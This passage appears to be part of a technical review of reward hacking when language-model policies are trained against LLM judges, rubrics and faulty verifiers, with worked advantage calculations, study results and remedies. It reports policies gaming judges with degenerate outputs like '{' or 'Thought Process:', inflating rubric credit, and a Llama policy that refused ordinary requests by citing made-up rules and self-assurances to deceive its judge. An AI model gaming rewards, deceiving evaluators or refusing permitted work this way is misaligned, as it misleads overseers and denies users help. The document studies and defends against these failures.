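Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a hard question. The judge rejects seven and wrongly accepts the eighth, which is just "{". The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the advantage of "{" is (1 − 0.125)/0.354 = 2.47. On an easier question, the judge might accept "{" and five right answers. The average is then 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.463, so the advantage of "{" is 0.54. The same mistake pushes the policy towards "{" more than four times as strongly on the hard question.

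The general formula for an accepted answer is

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-m)}{8m}},$$

where $m$ is the share of the eight answers that the judge accepts. Lyu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. The definition used earlier would give 2.65 and 0.58.

In each of 12 pairs of runs, one run trained on hard questions and the other on easy ones, with everything else the same. The untrained policy had solved the hard questions once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. The policy learned to exploit the judge on the hard set in seven pairs and never on the easy set, even for patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4. Early in training, judges prone to these errors accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard questions and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as large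 an advantage on hard questions as on easy ones. The two sets also drew on different sources in different proportions, which might have contributed to the difference in exploitation.

An exploit that the judge accepts only some of the time faces another obstacle on easy questions. If the judge accepts it with probability $f$, its average advantage in a large group is

$$\frac{f-m}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}.$$

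With $f$ at 0.6, the average advantage is +1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of all answers and −0.08 when it accepts 64%. On the easy questions, the policy would learn to avoid the exploit because honest answers receive more reward. Multiplying the average advantage by the pattern's frequency predicted exploitation slightly better than exposure did, with an AUC of 0.993.

### Biases injected into a rubric judge

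Judges overrate some answers that are never good, such as "{", but many of the features they overrate also occur in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied four such features: certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. They added a known bias to a rubric judge by having a second judge check each answer for one feature and add 0.5 to the reward if it found it.

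They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. They defined the start of exploitation as the step by which the rewards with and without the bonus had clearly diverged and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio in this table is the odds of finding the feature in good answers divided by the odds of finding it in the others, during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

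| Feature | Instructions: odds ratio | Instructions: start | Health: odds ratio | Health: start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | – | Never | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 | – | Never |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 0.57 | Step 460 |

The policy began exploiting six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Within each set of tasks, exploitation started earlier for biases with higher odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces features that accompany good answers, so the policy produces them more often and receives the bonus sooner. They think the feature was too rare in the two runs without exploitation, but might have spread with more training. This would fit the results on exposure, but six start times are little evidence for a general rule.

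Once the policy has found a feature the judge favors, how fast the feature spreads seems to depend on how easily the model can produce it. In five of the six runs, the feature's share rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after the policy found it. The exception was the fixed format, which the untrained model produced only 66% of the time when asked, compared with 95 to 100% for the other features. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 hardly affected how fast the format spread.

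### Overrated answers and preserved rankings

A judge can also misjudge quality by a wide margin without misleading the policy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues tested this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), using a task whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role, and a good explanation cited exactly the ones that determined the decision. Training on the exact reward for 150 steps raised the model's true score from 0.731 out of 1 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

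The researchers then replaced the exact reward with faulty ones. One faulty reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it never penalised irrelevant features. The policy learned to cite more features, and in one run the average number rose from 5.1 to 8.6, although three can be enough. The true scores in the two runs fell to 0.667 and 0.639, while the faulty reward gave the policy from the first run a score of 0.94.

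Another faulty reward used an outdated set of rules with one rule missing. Its scores were more than 0.3 too low by the end, but a uniform shift doesn't affect GRPO. The reward still ranked most explanations correctly, and the policies trained on it reached 0.875 and 0.840. An LLM judge, Claude Haiku, was also safe in the single run that used it. It scored the worse of two explanations higher about 9% of the time, and the policy trained on it reached 0.865.

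Random errors made the policy worse here instead of merely slowing its learning. When the reward had a 15% chance of misreading each feature, it misread at least one in about 80% of the explanations. The true scores fell to 0.678 and 0.648, below the starting level and almost as low as with the reward that encouraged padding.

For the same number of ranking mistakes, rewards that overrated answers did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and two base models. The reward that ignored irrelevant features lowered the true score in all ten runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the several explanations they tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the difference.

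## What happens to answer quality during training against a judge

Researchers planted the faults in most of the experiments in the previous section. Others have trained policies against ordinary judges and had a gold evaluator score the answers at intervals during training. Drift is a widening gap between the training judge's scores and the gold evaluator's.

Suppose a judge gives a policy's letters of advice an average of 6.0 out of 9 before training, and the gold evaluator gives them 5.5. After 300 steps the averages are 8.0 and 6.5, and after 1,000 steps they are 9.0 and 4.0. The gap grows from 0.5 to 1.5 and then to 5.0. At step 300 the letters are still better than at the start and the judge only overstates the improvement, so drift doesn't always mean that training has done harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for the later stage, in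 which the true reward falls as the measured reward rises.

### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before its answers get worse. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers, at OpenAI, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained the policy only on a smaller model's score and used the gold model to evaluate its answers.

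The smaller model's score kept rising during training. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, this formula fits the gold score in reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The score is back at its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start.

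Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy doesn't change and the reward model picks the answer it scores highest out of $n$. Here the gain is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which falls back to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labelled pairs gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the start, with almost the same gap between the two scores. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on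 their settings.

Simple noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the smaller model's score were the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, with $X$ normally distributed too. The expected gain in the gold score would then be a fixed share of the measured gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances were equal, half of every measured gain would be real, and the gold score would never fall. The gold score did fall, so some of the reward model's errors must have been of another kind, presumably errors that depend on features the policy can produce. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall with methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

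### Non-reasoning judges and falling gold scores

Liu and colleagues applied this design to LLM judges. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models as judges on those scores.

The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score alone. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion, because they cost more to train and run. They first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and score, and then trained with GRPO for the reward

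$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the gold score and $\hat s$ the judge's. A judge that gave 5 to an answer with a gold score of 7 therefore earned 0.95.

These judges supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. At several points in training, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 test prompts.

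With the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold scores rose at first, but all had fallen badly by the end. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak. Even the largest judge didn't prevent the decline, nor did any of the four KL penalty strengths that Liu and colleagues tried with it.

### High scores for unhelpful answers

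The policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got nearly the highest possible score from their judges, but their gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Based on these two scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 of the answers. In these, the Llama policy consistently used a strategy it had learned in training, which was to refuse ordinary requests by citing made-up rules and add its own assurance that the refusal was correct. In one case, it refused to write an essay on habits, and gpt-oss-120b scored the refusal 9 out of 9 despite the rule against answers written to trick the judge. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

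They also tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed rival. The prompts come from a different source, and GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. These scores include the benchmark's correction for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
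| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

On creative writing, GPT-4.1 ranked both versions of a small open model above itself. The policy trained with the pairwise judge also got its scores by deceiving the judge, but used a somewhat different method. The two Qwen policies did less well on this benchmark. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models.

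A second language model can catch mistakes specific to the first, as gpt-oss-120b did with the non-reasoning judges, but comparing their scores can't expose an error that both make. Shared errors were likely here because gpt-oss-120b was used to train the judges, but the policy also got undeserved high scores from GPT-4.1, which was not. In this experiment, reading roughly 100 answers revealed what the automatic scores had missed.

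The slow gains before step 700 may have been real improvements, but Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of the policies' answers that would settle this.

### Distillation, rubrics and reasoning effort

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the reasoning judges gave such different results. In this table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

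| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

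A judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on fixed answers did not predict the gold scores of policies trained against it. The judge that used rubrics gpt-oss-120b had written for each request agreed with the gold evaluator most often, but its policies still ended with low gold scores. The two reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters differed by less than a point in agreement but had opposite effects on the policies. The difference between them was that one had first been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

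The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning had an agreement of 79.9, and the policies trained against it exploited it severely. Another of the same size that wrote about 200 tokens had an agreement of 86.0 and trained policies that scored better. Neither matched the judge that wrote about 980 tokens.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold evaluator's reasoning and needs to reason at sufficient length. But the high gold scores came at least partly from deception, and the judge's training may explain this. A judge trained to reason like the gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, will probably accept the same bad arguments, so a policy that learns to deceive the judge can deceive gpt-oss-120b too. These comparisons therefore can't show whether a judge is better or just reproduces gpt-oss-120b's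 mistakes more closely.

Raychev and colleagues mostly got better-rated policies from judges that didn't reason, which appears to conflict with the other study. The same problem affects this comparison, because in each study the language model used as the gold evaluator missed an obvious fault.

Two smaller tests suggest that reasoning alone isn't enough. An untrained Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned before scoring soon gave its policies higher scores, but their gold scores improved only slightly. A trained 1.7B reasoning judge led to a higher peak gold score than a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but the gold scores then declined.

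### A rubric judge that gives too much credit

When the judge uses a rubric, a policy can gain undeserved reward in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be poor because the rubric leaves something out.

Suppose a rubric for the letter to the friend who wants to become a nurse asks for a discussion of lost income. A judge that gives credit for the words "think about money" has made an error. If a letter covers every point in the rubric but takes nine pages, the judge may have applied the rubric correctly, in which case the fault lies in the rubric.

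Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead of one gold evaluator. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. On the starting policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, disagreed on 8% in both subjects.

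With the weak judge, the measured reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong judge, the two stayed close together. To see what the policy was gaining credit for, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts every 25 steps:

$$\text{wrong share} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and all three panel models reject criteria that make up 4 of that 10, the wrong share is 40%.

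| Subject | Weak judge, early | Weak judge, late | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The pattern was the same for larger policies. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The wrong share can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more. Verdicts and answers vary between checks, so some false credits will always be new, and they make up a larger share when real progress slows. If a policy gains 60 deserved credits and 40 false ones between two checks, the wrong share is 40%. If it then gains only 20 deserved credits and another 40 false ones, the share rises to 67%. The growing gap between the judge's reward and the panel's score is better evidence of drift.

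Scores on HealthBench followed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The policy trained with the weak judge therefore lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200, but still finished well above its starting score.

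Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort the 53,447 wrong credits from their four runs by cause. In 36% of cases the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole, for example by crediting two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In 35% it inferred something that the answer did not state. In the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies wrote more text that came close to meeting the criteria, and don't seem to have relied on a single trigger phrase.

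The panel is an imperfect standard. When compared with medical experts' criterion-by-criterion marks, its unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and failures equal weight. The strong judge scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3, so the panel was only slightly closer to the experts than the strong judge. The answers in this comparison came from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to satisfy a rubric.

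### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge corrects only the first problem. To examine the second, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model's answers with the final answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

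They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the balance of criteria in the rubrics. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to accuracy or things it should avoid. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for accuracy and things to avoid. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. The researchers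 note that this is a correlation, and they did not test the explanation by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

The 78.4% figure also depends on the instructions for judging without a rubric. The models had to pay special attention to false claims and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the starting model here. The researchers report no comparison by doctors or patients.

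Answer quality still fell with a stronger judge, but by less. In medicine, the overall rating fell more than twice as far with the weak judge as with the strong one, and in science it fell about five times as far.

HealthBench scores did not reflect much of this loss. The policy trained with the strong judge gained about ten points on HealthBench, while the panel's overall rating of its answers to the same questions, given without rubrics, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. About three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is for things an answer should contain. A policy can therefore improve on HealthBench while its answers get worse in ways that rubrics rarely penalise. This adds to the doubts about the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

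### Policies that exploited judges with reference answers

Giving the judge a reference answer makes its task easier but doesn't always prevent reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge to compare each answer with the reference. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and almost all the others were similar openings. The judge rated about 90% of these outputs correct.

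Policies often begin ordinary answers with such phrases, so this one may have come up often enough for the policy to find it. The run included a KL penalty, but it was too weak to stop the collapse. Unlike the drift with rubrics, this failure is obvious to anyone who reads a few of the outputs.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a case in which training against a more accurate judge produced a worse policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using a rule checker and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that reviewed only the answers the rules rejected. GPT-4o, the gold evaluator, marked answers to 1,000 training questions at each stage.

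The researchers tried the small model as it was and after fine-tuning it to check answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Both columns cover only answers that the rules had rejected:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Best average on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules and the original judge | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
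| Rules and the fine-tuned judge | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning improved the judge on both measures. But after about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as "{", or with long, meaningless text. The average of 55.6 comes from the best stage of that run, before training collapsed.

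The original judge had similar weaknesses that the policy did not exploit. In direct tests, it accepted empty symbols as answers 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. But both runs started from the same policy, so chance may also have contributed, especially in which answers the policy happened to try.

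### Runs in which the answers improved

The same experiments contain some of the clearest evidence that a judge can help. With the original judge, the policy's best average score was 2.3 points higher than with rules alone, though training took about a quarter longer. The gain was 3.6 points on a set of general science questions, where the rule checker accepted only 47% of right answers.

Huang and colleagues also used xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter judge that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily to 21.7%. In the experiment with gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, policies exploited every judge that didn't reason. But the tasks were very different. xVerify compared a final answer with a reference, which leaves little to reason about, while the Qwen3 judges scored open-ended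 answers without a reference.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training on rewards from a rule checker with training on rewards from a model, and found that a strong model mattered more when answers were harder to check. General-purpose models also did better in its tests than models fine-tuned to check answers, which is consistent with what Huang and colleagues found with their own judge.

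Large differences in a judge's accuracy do matter. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In another, on programming, a policy's highest reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter checker and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Smaller differences in accuracy predict the result of training much less reliably, as the results with the fine-tuned judge and the judge with rubrics showed.

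Ma and colleagues measured gains on mostly multiple-choice tests, and Google measured gains with human raters. These results are even more convincing, because a policy can't achieve them just by producing answers that a judge scores highly.

### How far the evidence reaches

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on verifying agents, although companies now use agents widely.

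It isn't clear how the results would change with the much larger models of late 2026. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy overoptimised about as much as a smaller one, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern in all three policy sizes. However, the Llama policy exploited GPT-4.1 far more successfully than the two Qwen policies did, so results from one family of models may not hold for another. A more capable policy may produce exploits that a small one would not, but a more capable judge may reject exploits that worked in these experiments.

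Two training runs with the same settings can also end differently by chance. Mahmoud and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs, so their error margins cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between runs. According to Gupta and Joshi, several other central results rest on a single run, or on one pairing of a policy with a judge.

The gold evaluators in these experiments were all models too. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's on 1,000 answers and found almost perfect agreement, with a kappa of 0.93. Those answers came from ordinary models, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4o would agree with people about answers from a policy that had learned to deceive judges.

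The results researchers observe can also depend on how long they train the model. The Llama policy's gold score began to rise quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, while the rubric experiments stopped before step 500.

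## Ways to make the reward more reliable

Researchers have tested most remedies for an unreliable reward against only one kind of error. This matters because a remedy that keeps correct answers from being rejected won't stop a policy that has learned to earn reward by writing "{". Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

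### Restraining the policy

A KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its starting distribution, where the judge is presumably most reliable, but it doesn't correct the judge. If the policy ends up always writing one answer that it originally wrote with probability $p$, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$ and the penalty is $\beta\log(1/p)$. For an exploit that made up one in 1,000 answers at the start, the penalty is $6.9\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.005, that is 0.035, which hardly matters if the exploit raises the reward by 0.5. The penalty would outweigh that gain only if $\beta$ exceeded 0.07, and a penalty that strong also discourages useful changes.

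Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the KL penalty with a charge on the steepness of the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \rVert^2.$$

The gradient is large where a small change in the policy's parameters would change the average reward a lot. The penalty therefore steers training towards flat regions, where small changes hardly affect the reward.

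Suppose two answers both say that the ball has zero acceleration, but one contains extra brackets. If a judge gives one a 1 and the other a 5, at least one score must be wrong, because the answers mean the same thing. A policy that depends on such a jump in score is at a sharp peak, where a small change to the policy can greatly reduce its reward. Ackermann and colleagues prove that more of these jumps imply a less accurate reward, provided that true quality varies smoothly. Their proof covers continuous actions, so it motivates the claim for text but doesn't establish it.

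They tested both penalties on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saw the right answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. These are the policies' accuracies on test problems:

| Penalty | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL | 24.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
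| Gradient | 41.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The starting model rarely writes such strings, so the KL penalty for them is large. The other penalty discourages sharp peaks in the score, such as a jump caused by a change in formatting. The best policy trained with the judge still scored five points lower than the one trained with a rule checker and no penalty.

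In other work, a KL penalty has failed to prevent collapse. The policy of Zhao and colleagues still collapsed into "Thought Process:", an opening that policies often write anyway. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ in all their runs, but policies trained on two confidence rewards still collapsed. These penalties were probably too weak, and the exploits too close to the starting model's usual text.

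Gradient regularisation adds little training time. In one set of experiments it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total time grew by only about 1%. Its main weakness is that it may not help when a judge makes the same error across a broad range of answers. If a judge overrates all long, confident letters, for example, similar letters get similar scores, and there is no sharp peak in the reward for the penalty to steer the policy away from. Ackermann and colleagues didn't observe this problem, but they warn that the penalty could encourage reward hacking in such cases.

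### Repairing the judge's verdicts

Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting right answers, while language models tend to err by accepting wrong ones. In the hybrid checker of Huang and colleagues, a language model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. On a fixed set of answers, this raised the acceptance rate for right answers by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still right. In training, it raised scores by 2.3 points on average and increased training time by 25.7%.

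The hybrid reduces false negatives but doesn't protect against reward hacking. For example, when the rules reject the answer "{", it goes to the language model and earns the full reward if the model accepts it. The run with the fine-tuned judge collapsed this way. Gupta and Joshi describe a faster hybrid, TinyV, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step, but its developers didn't report how often its model accepts wrong answers.

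To harden a judge against false positives, developers collect wrong answers that it accepts, label them as wrong and train the judge on them. According to Gupta and Joshi, one team's hardened judges made over 90% fewer false positives on average during training, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judges recurred. However, a new search found other empty answers that the hardened judges sometimes accepted. Hardening removes known weaknesses, so developers have to repeat it as policy training exposes new ones.

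If developers know a judge's error rates, they can also correct the training signal. With a false-positive rate $a$ and a false-negative rate $b$, the corrected reward

$$\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. But GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels this correction completely, so developers have to apply it afterwards. One method needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small model. When the rule checker wrongly rejected certain formats, this raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when the reference answers contained the policy's own typical mistakes, and nobody has tested it against an exploitable error.

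### Proofs, purchased labels and trusted checks

Majority voting fails when most of the policy's answers share a mistake, so Chen and colleagues added a proof checker. The policy answers a question eight times. A program then translates the most common answer into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and searches for a proof. If it finds one, the answers that agree with the proved result earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

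The search can also fail when the majority is right, so the policy needs a fallback reward for failed searches. The researchers designed theirs to penalise the unproved majority and favour the more popular of the remaining answers. Suppose four of eight answers agree on a result that the program can't prove, three give a second result and one gives a third. With the researchers' settings, the GRPO advantages are −0.02 for the majority, +0.84 for the second group and −2.42 for the lone answer. The fallback therefore barely discourages the majority and reinforces the runner-up, although nothing shows that it is right.

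This fallback still worked better than the alternatives. For the smallest policy, the average over nine tests was 35.40 with the fallback, 33.48 with no reward after a failed proof and 28.26 with a reward for the unproved majority. Training on the true answers gave 35.56. The fallback also matched training on the true answers for two larger policies, with 31.85 against 31.53 for one and 43.90 under both methods for the other.

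The program can still accept a wrong answer, because a valid proof may prove a mistranslation of the question. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. The method also works only for questions that a program can state formally, so it can't be used for letters of advice.

Another option is to get true answers for a few questions and use majority votes for the rest. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose the questions by how much a true answer would change the policy's update. They measured this as the distance between the list of advantages calculated from the true answer and the list calculated from the vote.

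Suppose five of eight answers wrongly say that the ball has zero acceleration and the other three are right. The vote gives the wrong answers an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29, while the true answer gives them −0.77 and +1.29. The distance between these two sets of advantages is 5.66, the largest possible for eight answers, because every advantage has the same size but the opposite sign. If all eight answers were wrong, the true answer would make every advantage zero and the distance would be at most 2.83. Having the true answer therefore helps most when some of the policy's answers are right but are outvoted.

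The researchers can't calculate this distance before buying the answer, so they trained two small networks to predict it from the lengths of the responses, the spread of the votes and the policy's internal activations. They trained on the vote where it looked reliable, bought answers for 20% of the questions and discarded the rest. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
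|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| True answers for a targeted 20%, reliable votes | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All true answers | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Labeling randomly chosen questions didn't help, and most other ways of choosing questions also ended in collapse. But the targeted method, unlike the random one, also discards doubtful questions. When the researchers chose questions by the exact distance but kept the votes for all the others, the 8B model scored only 39.51. Removing wrong votes may therefore matter as much as choosing the right questions to label.

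Developers can also use a trusted checker at regular intervals. Egashira and colleagues tried this with the faulty arithmetic checkers they had built. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the trusted checker was used every ten steps, training was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

The interval between trusted checks matters partly because it changes the average reward for exploiting the faulty checker. If "python" earns 0 from the trusted checker and 1 from the faulty one, its average reward is 0.9 when every tenth step is trusted and 0.5 when every second step is. In the same team's earlier test, the policy didn't exploit "python" when it worked only half the time. But if developers can run the trusted checker on half of all steps, they might as well use it for most of the reward. Egashira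 and colleagues say the field still needs remedies that don't depend on full access to such a checker.

### Updating the critic and the rubric

A fixed judge becomes easier to satisfy as the policy learns what the judge tends to reward. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic alongside the policy to keep finding new faults. For each answer, the critic names one criterion that the answer probably fails, such as the accuracy of a birth year in a biography. An outside validator then checks whether the answer meets that criterion. The critic earns a reward if the answer fails, and the policy earns one if it passes.

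An answer meets every criterion only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so one well-chosen check can stand in for many. The training objective is

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y,c)],$$

where $R$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the critic's criterion $c$, and 0 otherwise.

Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator checked facts in them against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 0.653 to 0.889 with the critic and to 0.867 when the validator checked every fact. The method with the critic needed about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for checking every fact.

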